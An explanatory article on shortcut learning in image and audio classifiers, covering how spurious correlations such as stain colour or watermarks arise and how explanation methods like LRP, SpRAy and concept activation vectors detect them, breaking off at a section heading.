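# Removing spurious correlations from training data with explanation methods and randomised pipeline artefacts

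## Shortcuts and pipeline artefacts in training data

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. Most current image classifiers are neural networks that learn to do this from labelled examples. Those examples nearly always contain spurious correlations, which are associations between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but are not part of the task and may not hold when the model is used. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model has learned to rely on. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

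*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines spurious correlations. It divides the input features into those relevant to the task and the rest, and it counts any correlation between one of the rest and the label as spurious, even a correlation of exactly 1. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. A model that sorts bird photographs into water birds and land birds by the look of the bird should ignore the background, while one that sorts the same photographs by habitat should use the background and ignore the bird. A person has to specify which task is intended, because no statistic computed from the photographs can determine it.

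In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues call a model that scores well by using a shortcut a "Clever Hans predictor". Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

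### Two hospitals, two colours

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) build a tumour classifier using images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images that show either healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases. Because the hospitals use different laboratory equipment, slides from hospital A have a pink cast and slides from hospital B are more purple. Delzer and Bender suppose that hospital A mostly carries out preventive examinations while hospital B specialises in treating breast cancer, so most of A's slides show healthy tissue and most of B's show tumours. A model trained on these slides can be right nearly every time by learning the colour difference and labelling pink slides "healthy" and purple slides "tumour".

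The survey would call the hospital correlation sampling-induced, since it exists only because of how somebody collected the data. It calls the correlation between water birds and water world-induced, because water birds live on water. Better sampling can remove the hospital correlation, but the water bird correlation would remain even in a perfect sample of the world's birds.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Tissue slides also contain signs of where they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined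 ten large networks pretrained on tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode the medical centre.

### Why training settles on the colour

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average error on the training examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. The error depends on whether the answers are right, not on how the network reached them. In Delzer and Bender's data, colour agrees with the label on 98% of the slides, so a network can classify 98% of them correctly from colour alone. This explains why the shortcut is available, but not why networks use it when the tissue would predict the label even more accurately.

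The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured it on Waterbirds, a standard photo dataset in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. They trained ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, and every few passes through the data they recorded its average output for land birds on land, using the full photograph, the bird alone and the background alone. The response to the background converged much faster than the response to the bird.

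They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Write β_s for the strength of the spurious feature, β_c for the strength of the real one, and α for the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

then there is an initial stretch of training during which the network's expected output leans towards the right answer wherever the cue agrees with the label and towards the wrong answer wherever it disagrees. For the hospital slides α is 0.98, so the factor in brackets is 0.96, and the colour has to be only about 4% stronger than the tissue signal to win the early race. At α = 0.5 the factor is zero and the colour gets no head start at all, however vivid it is. The theorem covers early training only, in a mathematically simplified setting, and Fazla and Hashemi treat the two strengths as unknown quantities, so the condition is better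 at explaining a failure than at predicting one on a new dataset.

The remaining 2% of slides, where colour gives the wrong answer, often fail to shift the network from colour to tissue later in training. Delzer and Bender point out that a large network can memorise a few exceptions. Training error then falls to zero while the network still relies on colour.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, which bears on how much data a model would need to stop relying on the colour. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the labels given the model's predictions. The first number is fixed for a given model, and the second grows with the number of examples. With few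 examples, a model that takes few bits to write down gives the shortest total description, even if it makes mistakes.

Under their formula, a colour rule that is right 98% of the time leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per label, or about 141 bits over 1,000 slides. A tissue rule that never erred would save those 141 bits, so it would be preferred only if it took fewer than 141 extra bits to describe. Recognising metastases almost certainly takes far more. With 100,000 slides in the same proportions, the saving is about 14,100 bits, which may be enough to make the tissue rule preferable. On this account, more data can help even if the new data are exactly as lopsided as the old.

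More data can also hurt. Marty and colleagues predict that with still more data, a learner will move beyond the robust feature to complicated, unreliable cues that slightly improve accuracy. They tested both predictions on modified handwritten digits, with colour as the simple cue and a bank of arbitrary watermark patterns as the complicated one. The dataset sizes at which trained networks changed features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. The test used digits with planted cues, and the theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, which will not hold for real slides. Still, the result fits an observation by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcut opportunities in real datasets do not disappear with more data.

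Simplicity bias only partly explains why networks learn spurious features. According to the survey, networks sometimes learn a spurious feature that is no easier to learn than the real one, and they also tend to learn the spurious feature when the real one is noisier. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, matters as well. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digits that carry a spurious pixel. While the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and gradient descent's preference for dominant features helped. As the pixel grew more intense, Muon, which learns several features at once, performed better. There seems to be no general cure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that none is known, and proposes a candidate that retrains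 the network while blocking the dominant directions in its weights.

### Why an ordinary test set does not show the fault

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set. This guards against memorisation, but it also gives the test set the same spurious correlations as the training set.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images laid out in the same way. Judging by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have given that result, so testing on similar images cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers controlled for position, performance fell to random guessing,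 which showed that the network had learned to judge by position.

The equivalent check for the hospital slides is to compute accuracy separately for each group of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. The group shares below are those of Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets. The accuracies are calculated for a hypothetical model that uses only colour.

| Group | Share of data | Answer from colour alone | Accuracy |
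|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A (pink) | 49% | Healthy | 100% |
| Healthy, hospital B (purple) | 1% | Tumour | 0% |
| Tumour, hospital A (pink) | 1% | Healthy | 0% |
| Tumour, hospital B (purple) | 49% | Tumour | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 98%. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four figures in the last column, is 50%, no better than chance. Worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0% because the model misses every tumour at the screening hospital. A model that used the tissue properly and was 95% accurate in every group would score three points lower than the colour model on overall accuracy, so a developer who chose the model with the best test score would wrongly choose the colour model.

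Computing group accuracies requires knowing the value of the spurious feature for each example. For the slides, this is the hospital. Group accuracies therefore can't be computed for a cue that nobody has noticed. They are also hard to measure for small groups. A test set of 200 slides in these proportions has two slides in each minority group, so the accuracy in each can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

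### Cues in the content and traces of the pipeline

Some spurious features are visible in the image, such as the background behind a bird or a watermark. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the best-known case. The winning method in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark, because many of the horse photographs that the organisers had automatically collected from Flickr happened to carry one. The watermark was visible to anyone who looked, but organisers and participants missed it for years.

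A pipeline artefact is a trace left in an example by how somebody captured, stored or processed it. The hospital colour is a visible artefact. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol among the causes of differences between medical centres, and some of these will leave marks much harder to see than a purple cast. Samek and Müller mention networks that classified aeroplanes with the help of padding, the filler that software adds around an image to give it the required shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks can also use high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye.

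File handling can easily create such a pattern. JPEG compression discards more fine detail at lower quality settings. If hospital A archives its slides at high quality and hospital B at low quality, the compression trace predicts the label exactly as well as the colour does. A developer who notices and corrects the purple still leaves this second cue in the dataset.

Many pipeline artefacts are easy to reproduce in software. A program can save a slide image again at a different compression quality, or resize it by a different method, without changing the tissue it shows. Putting a water bird in front of a forest, by contrast, takes a new photograph or fairly careful image editing.

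### Explanations, and what "removing" a correlation means

One of the two remedies starts from an explanation of a trained model. An attribution map, usually a heatmap, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. A concept activation vector is a direction in the model's internal representation that stands for a concept, such as the presence of a watermark, and the model's sensitivity to the concept is how much its output changes along that direction. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that flips the decision. For example, if turning a healthy slide from pink to purple changes the answer to "tumour", the model is using colour as a shortcut. Other methods rank the training examples by how well they represent, or how much they influenced, what the model has learned, which can reveal a bias in the data. Some methods analyse whole collections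 of explanations; SpRAy, for example, clusters attribution maps. All of these methods give evidence of what the output depends on, but whether it should depend on that has to be judged from the task.

Once the cue is known, "removing" the correlation can mean three different things.

The most direct remedy is to delete the cue from the examples. A watermark is simple to mask or paint over with a generative model. Hospital-specific slide colour is harder to remove. Converting every slide to greyscale deletes the pink and purple, but it may also remove useful stain contrast, and it leaves the compression trace in place.

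Another approach is to leave the cue in the examples but break its association with the label. Marty and colleagues do this by randomly shuffling a feature's values across their digits. The colours still appear in the same proportions but no longer predict the digit. In the terms of Fazla and Hashemi's condition, α drops to 0.5. With real slides, a developer can take equal numbers from each of the four groups, but the smallest group limits how many. If 1,000 slides include only ten in each minority group, a balanced set keeps 40. The developer can instead make new examples for the small groups, for instance by generating purple slides of healthy tissue.

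The developer can instead leave the data unchanged and stop the model from using the spurious cue. Some methods remove the direction that encodes the cue from the model's internal representation. Others change the training objective to penalise sensitivity to the cue or to give more weight to the group on which the model performs worst.

In explanation-based correction, an explanation identifies the cue, and the developer may then mask it, rebalance the data with counterfactual images, or project a concept direction out of the model. Randomisation only breaks the association between the cue and the label. During training, it draws the pipeline settings independently of the label, so that a heavily compressed slide is as likely to be healthy as cancerous. It requires a list of settings to vary rather than an explanation of the model, and it has no effect on settings missing from the list.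 Every slide still carries some compression trace, and randomisation does not directly change what the model represents. A network may still encode compression quality after it no longer predicts the label, and this may disturb the network's predictions about the tissue. The extent to which both happen is called metadata sensitivity.

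## Finding a shortcut with explanation methods

Finding an unknown shortcut with explanation methods usually takes four steps. An auditor explains many of the model's predictions, sorts the explanations into groups, and works out what each group has in common. The auditor then changes the suspected cue in some inputs to see whether the predictions change. This last step is needed because a heatmap depends on the assumptions of the method used to calculate it, and it can highlight a cue that has little effect on the model's predictions.

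Searching the model's internal activations for unusual examples is simpler than using explanations, but it can miss shortcuts. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested such a search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added a tiny grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures and ran an outlier detector designed for tampered training data. It did barely better than chance at picking out the patched pictures, but it worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those as aeroplanes. A patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so it does not stand out among the others. Only the model's use of the patch is unusual, and an explanation can show that.

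### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of this work uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way of computing attribution maps. LRP takes the model's score for a class and divides it among the inputs, working backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron's share of the score is its relevance, and the neuron passes this down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Delzer and Bender write the basic rule as

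R_ij = (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributed to it (activation times connecting weight), and R_ij is the part of R_j that goes to neuron i. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the parts it gets from each.

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons (A and B) and an output neuron for "tumour". For one slide, x₁ = 2 measures how purple the slide is and x₂ = 1 measures how abnormal the cells look. Neuron A weights both inputs by 1 and outputs 3. Neuron B weights x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 1 and outputs 2. The output neuron weights A by 2 and B by 1, so the tumour score is 6 + 2 = 8.

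In the backward pass, A gets a relevance of 6 and B gets 2, because those are their contributions to the score of 8. Colour supplied two thirds of A's total, so it gets 4 of A's 6, and the cells get the other 2. Colour supplied half of B's total, so each input gets 1 from B. Colour therefore has a total relevance of 5 and the cells have 3. These add up to the original score of 8, and because relevance is conserved in this way, an auditor can read a heatmap as a breakdown of the score.

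A gradient map would rank the two inputs in the opposite order. Raising x₁ by one unit adds 2.5 to the score, while raising x₂ by one unit adds 3, so the score is more sensitive to the cells. LRP ranks colour first because this slide is very purple. LRP is usually better for finding shortcuts, since the auditor wants to know what produced the model's actual answer.

Contributions in real networks can also be negative. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator in the rule approaches zero and the shares become very large. Anders and colleagues therefore use different versions of the rule at different depths, including one for the middle layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions. A heatmap depends on these choices as well as on the model.

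### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

One heatmap can easily miss a shortcut because the cue may be absent from that image. In PASCAL VOC, the copyright tag that served as a shortcut for the horse class appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who checked five at random would have roughly a one in three chance of seeing no tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by sorting the maps for a whole class at once. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure as follows:

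1. Compute an attribution map h for every image of interest, normally the images of one class. Shrinking the maps makes the analysis faster and often more robust.
2. Build a similarity graph in which each map is a node. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours and give each link the weight s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they differ. The setting σ controls how fast it falls.
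3. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹S. Here S is the table of link weights, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix holding each node's total link weight.
4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Each row is now a short list of coordinates for one map. This is the spectral embedding.
5. Cluster the rows with an ordinary method such as k-means, and plot them in two dimensions.
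6. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decide what they share.

A small example with four maps shows what the Laplacian L does. Maps 1 and 2 are identical and bright on the tag, while maps 3 and 4 are identical and bright on the horse. A link of weight 1 joins the maps within each pair, and no links join the two pairs. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. Zero appears once for every disconnected piece of the graph, so the two zeros here indicate two strategies. Their eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each map's entries in these two vectors serve as its coordinates, so both tag maps are at (1, 0) and both horse maps are at (0, 1), which any clustering method can separate. Real graphs have weak links between the groups, so the smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the analyst looks for a gap between them and the rest.

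Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters when they applied SpRAy to the horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two came from the copyright tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape photographs, presumably because the tag's position differs between the formats. A person had to recognise that these two clusters had the same cause. A person also has to decide whether the classifier should rely on the hurdles, which are related to horses but will be absent when the horse is in a field.

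The classifier with the tag problem was an older type of model. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network on the same photographs. It used the horse and rider and seemed sound, and they had noticed nothing wrong when they looked through its heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. SpRAy then showed unusually large eigenvalue gaps for the aeroplane class, and one cluster contained images that the network recognised by their padding, which was mostly plain blue. Padding the pictures differently changed the network's output considerably. Here an explanation method found a pipeline artefact that nobody was looking for, though it helped that the artefact occupied a definite strip of the image.

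### Confirming that the model uses the cue

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the horse classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's "horse" decision weakened greatly. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and the label changed to "horse".

The cutting and pasting tests are worth doing together. Cutting a piece out of a picture damages it, and the damage alone can lower the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a control for this, because the same cut barely changed the neural network's decision. The pasting result is harder to attribute to damage, since general damage to a picture of a car would not be expected to get it classified as a horse.

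Cutting and pasting a cue works only if the cue looks the same in every image. Many cues vary too much, including several that Anders and colleagues found when they applied SpRAy to a much larger dataset.

### A thousand classes of ImageNet

An analyst can compare eigenvalue gaps by eye for 20 classes, but ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, has 1,000. Anders and colleagues automated the comparison with a separability score, which is high when the clusters in a class are far apart relative to the spread within each. They averaged the score over several clusterings of each class, then ranked the classes and inspected the suspicious ones.

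The model was VGG-16, a widely used image network, and the artefacts were varied. Some garbage truck pictures had a watermark that the network used. The carton class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and another in Latin letters in the corner. Mountain bike pictures had a distinctive grey border. Many laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it. For the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the network responded to the heads of the shop mannequins wearing them.

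Anders and colleagues tested how far the ranking could be trusted by examining the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judging for themselves whether each contained an artefact. The score was a good guide among the top 20 but close to useless in the other two sets, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts too. An auditor can therefore use high scores to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out an artefact.

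The class "swimming trunks" shows why inspection is hard to automate. SpRAy split it into 32 clusters. The two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that looked alike. The third contained bare male torsos, a shortcut because they often appear with swimming trunks. A program that flagged only the most distinct cluster would have raised a false alarm and missed this shortcut.

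The torsos also separated best at an intermediate layer of the network, whereas the laptop lid and the grey border separated best in the pixels. LRP assigns a relevance to every neuron, so SpRAy can cluster relevances from any layer. An auditor looking for a stamp in a fixed position should cluster pixel heatmaps. For anything that moves or changes shape, deeper layers are probably better, but a person can't read their relevance maps directly as pictures.

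### Fitting a concept activation vector

When a cue can't be cut and pasted, an auditor can represent it with a concept activation vector, using one set of images with the cue and one without. The auditor usually feeds both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights form the vector. To measure how sensitive the model is to the cue, the auditor takes the gradient of the output with respect to the activations at that layer and computes its dot product with the vector.

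The two sets should come from the same class. In the two-hospital data, a linear classifier trained to separate all the purple slides from all the pink ones could use the tumours as well as the colour, and the resulting vector would mix the two. Delzer and Bender avoid this by comparing examples with and without the cue within a single class, such as purple and pink slides of healthy tissue. This leaves few examples. With 1,000 slides in the proportions described earlier, only ten are both purple and healthy.

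Even within a class, classifier weights can point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron's activation is a₁ = q + n, where q is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and n is noise unrelated to the cue. A second neuron records only the noise, so a₂ = n. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the noise and leaves exactly q. But adding the cue to an image changes only the first neuron, so the cue's true direction is (1, 0).

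The covariance-based version, called a pattern concept activation vector, avoids this error. It is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

the covariance of each activation with the cue label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label this equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), as it should. Delzer and Bender prefer this version when the aim is to find or alter the cue's direction. Classifier weights remain the better choice for deciding whether a given image contains the cue, since that is exactly what the classifier learned to do.

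### Plasters, collars and ears

Anders and colleagues used concept vectors to test a shortcut in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Researchers already knew that coloured plasters appear in the collection only beside melanocytic naevi, which are benign moles. A network that associates plasters with benign moles could miss a melanoma in a patient wearing a plaster.

Anders and colleagues added the plaster vector to the network's activations instead of pasting plasters onto photographs. At a late layer (layer 10), the network's average probability for the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and its probability for "naevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. At the input layer, adding the vector lowered both, which suggests that it only scrambled the picture. The useful result is the direction of the change at layer 10. The sizes of the changes depend on how much of the vector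 the experimenters added, so they do not measure how much a real plaster harms the network's predictions.

That test shows only that the vector represents something the network associates with naevi, which could be the plaster or the mole. So Anders and colleagues also applied LRP to the linear classifier that had produced the vector, to see which pixels it used. At layer 10, these were almost entirely on the plaster. At layer 4, some were on the mole, so the layer 4 vector represented a mixture of plaster and mole.

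Other vectors also mixed several features. In a dataset of faces, a network classified people as male partly by their shirt collars. The vector fitted to collars also responded to uncovered ears, since the men in the example pictures tended to have both. In ImageNet's stole class, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no method that learns from examples could have distinguished the corners from the stole. The auditor's choice of example images largely determines what a concept vector means, so a check like the one on the plasters seems nearly essential.

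### What a counterfactual shows

In Delzer and Bender's example, a network sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. Every photograph has a watermark in the bottom right corner, which is usually bold if the person is smiling and faint if not. The heatmaps show that the network relies on the watermark. In one picture of an unsmiling person, the mouth counts towards "not smiling" while an unusually bold watermark counts against it.

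A counterfactual would expose this more directly. The explainer would search for the smallest realistic change to an unsmiling face that makes the network classify it as smiling. If the mouth stayed straight and the watermark became bolder, the shortcut would be visible to anyone comparing the two pictures. If instead the mouth turned up and the watermark stayed the same, the network would be using the mouth, at least for that face. Sometimes both would change, and the auditor would then have to edit each separately to find which one mattered.

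This makes counterfactuals attractive for cues that have no separate location in the image. Slide colour covers the same pixels as the cells, so a heatmap that highlights the tissue can't show which of the two the model relies on. The pink-to-purple counterfactual described earlier shows that the model relies on colour for that image, and no separate confirmation is needed because the edit itself flipped the decision.

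The weak point is the program that edits the images, which must be able to draw the cue and keep the picture realistic. Without that restriction, the smallest change that flips a network's answer is often faint noise that means nothing to a person. Interpreting the edits takes little skill when the cue is a watermark, but for tissue slides it probably takes a pathologist to tell whether an edit changed the cells in a medically relevant way.

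### Naming the cue automatically: an audio test

With audio, naming is the most laborious step because an auditor has to listen to clips one at a time. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated most of this step with language models. Their pipeline silences random combinations of 100-millisecond segments and uses the changes in the classifier's output to estimate how much each segment matters. It keeps the top 10% of segments and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound. For each model, a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts that recur within that class and are absent from other classes. The pipeline keeps a concept if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

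To test the pipeline, Bolaños and colleagues built five training sets from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips. In each set, every clip of one target sound also contained a second, irrelevant sound. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on test clips of the target without the second sound. Recall in the table is the average of recall for the target and recall for everything else.

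| Target and planted sound | Recall with planted sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found (models agreeing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter (5 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound (3 of 6) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking (4 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

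The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the pipeline clearly identified three of those four. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", which an auditor could still follow up by listening to the clips. It correctly did not report the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use. It also reported none of the planted sounds when Bolaños and colleagues ran it on five classifiers trained without them.

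It produced some odd concepts, describing applause as "explosion", a small dog's high-pitched cries as "sneezing", and music cut off abruptly as "beep". It also described applause as "crowd noise", which had a basis in the data because 21 of the 30 clips carried crowd-related labels. A person has to listen to the clips to tell the mistakes from the discoveries, but this takes much less time than listening to everything.

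The evidence that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts is stronger for liquid than for birds. The clips with and without the planted sound come from different recordings, so one set may be easier to classify. The bird clips with wind do seem easier, since a classifier trained without wind scored 0.845 on them and 0.762 on the bird clips without wind. That difference would account for nearly half of the drop in the table. For liquid, the equivalent classifier scored 0.829 on both sets, so the large drop there is much more convincing. Mixing wind into the same bird recordings would have been a cleaner test.

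### When the auditor already suspects an attribute

Sometimes an auditor knows which attribute is likely to cause trouble, such as the medical centre or the patient's sex, but not how it shows up in the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case that compares heatmaps from three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second, a reference network, learns the same task from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced across the labels. The third learns to predict the attribute itself from the same balanced data.

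The method divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells from least to most important. Call the three rankings for an image u (audited), w (reference) and v (attribute). Achara and colleagues fit a straight line predicting u from w, another predicting v from w, and keep what each line fails to explain. The shortcut score is the correlation between these two leftovers,

ρ = corr(r_u|w, r_v|w).

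The correlation is high when the audited network and the attribute network share a pattern of emphasis that the reference network lacks. Each cell's contribution to the correlation can be shown as a map of the image. A cell can score highly if both networks rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower, so the audited network did not always use a bright cell heavily.

Achara and colleagues factorise the maps into eight recurring patterns and allow an image to belong partly to several, because averaging over a whole dataset would blur together shortcuts that affect different images. They ran this on five datasets with deliberately imbalanced training sets, using two types of network. In photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, the evidence for the task was mostly in the hair, while the shortcut evidence was lower in the picture. For one pattern, the model misclassified nine of the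 ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men, a rare group in the training data. In chest X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs. For tissue slides from different medical centres, the maps were mostly diffuse, as expected if the cue is colour.

The patterns are useful for deciding which images to check. Achara and colleagues estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of the ranked images contained well over a fifth of the errors across all the datasets and both types of network.

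Achara and colleagues were less successful at confirming that the highlighted regions caused the errors. When they masked the eighth of each image with the strongest task evidence, accuracy fell further than with random masks in every case but one. Masking the shortcut cells often left accuracy intact, but the gap between the best and worst groups shrank in some datasets and grew in others. They do not regard these tests as conclusive, partly because a masked image is unlike anything the network saw in training. The reference network can also be an imperfect standard of comparison. On the tissue slides, the balanced ResNet50 still had a gap of 0.28 between its best and worst groups, compared with 0.40 for the audited one.

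### Matching the method to the cue

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compare most directly what each method reveals. They used images of skin lesions and the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. The data already contained some artefacts, including plasters and rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in X-rays. The researchers added others, each to a single class: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, and static noise in one channel of the electrocardiogram.

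On melanoma pictures, SpRAy applied to pixel heatmaps easily found the black circle, which is always in the same place. It failed on the rulers, which lie at any angle, and the ruler pictures were scattered across the plot. When Pahde and colleagues clustered relevances from a deeper layer, the rulers formed their own group.

They also clustered the network's neurons instead of the images. Neurons that matter for the same images end up close together, and the auditor looks for groups far from the rest. This found neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint, and a related method that compares what activates each neuron found rulers and white hair. Extra brightness was hard to see among the neurons but easy to find by clustering images. A very strong shortcut can dominate its class so much that it doesn't show up as an outlier, as sometimes happened with the timestamp and the static noise. In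 such cases, Pahde and colleagues recommend splitting the class into its typical strategies and examining each one, including the common ones.

Together, the methods found every artefact in the study, but Pahde and colleagues knew what they were looking for. A cue that nobody has described in advance is much harder to recognise. Someone with no particular suspicion would benefit from clustering at more than one layer and inspecting the ordinary clusters as well as the strange ones.

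An unusual cluster may also reflect a strategy that is clinically valid but rarely used, as Pahde and colleagues point out. They want developers and medical experts to inspect the results together. A developer can recognise a timestamp unaided, but a dermatologist has to judge whether a tint comes from the camera or the lesion.

Once the experts have identified an artefact, finding the other affected images takes far less of their time. Pahde and colleagues fit a concept vector to the examples found so far and score every other image by the dot product of its activations with the vector. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels, and refits the vector. Vectors generally ranked the images better than the best single neuron did, but the results depended heavily on the layer, and early layers failed completely on pacemakers. The highest-scoring images labelled as free of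 rulers or pacemakers did contain them, so the existing labels were incomplete.

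## Shortcuts that explanations miss

The SpRAy searches of PASCAL VOC and ImageNet exposed cues that nobody had suspected, but specialists ran the searches on data that contained the cues. In many other tests, the researchers had planted the cue or knew of it from earlier work. An auditor who receives a finished model may have none of these advantages. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help such an auditor, and mostly found that they do not.

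### Three planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five bone-age groups, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis grade, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

They checked that each network had learned its cue by computing a spurious score. For the tag, they took X-rays that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, pasted the tag on, and measured the share that it now classified as pre-puberty. They called a network "spurious" if this score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

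They then computed heatmaps with four gradient-based attribution methods and compared the maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their bone-age results for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

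| Heatmaps compared | Tag, gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map marking only the cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps of images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

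A high score is good in the top row and bad in the other two. The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they barely marked the blur. The middle row represents an auditor who has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the auditor, because the faulty network's maps look too much like a sound network's. This conclusion seems right for guided backpropagation. For plain gradients, the similarity of 0.37 is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But an auditor rarely has a sound network for comparison, and two sound networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much. None of the study's measures tests for that variation.

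The bottom row shows false alarms: normal networks ignored the tag, but their maps still marked it, with a similarity to the ideal tag map of at least 0.41 for every method and dataset. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on editing chest X-rays, cites a possible reason. Some heatmaps stay nearly identical after researchers randomise the network's weights, which suggests that these heatmaps partly trace edges in the image.

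The blur figures should be treated with some caution because an appendix table that appears to report the same comparison under another name gives gradients a blur score of 0.70 instead of 0.21, with no explanation for the difference. The conclusion does have independent support from a 2021 assessment, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, that also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

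### Concepts and influential training images

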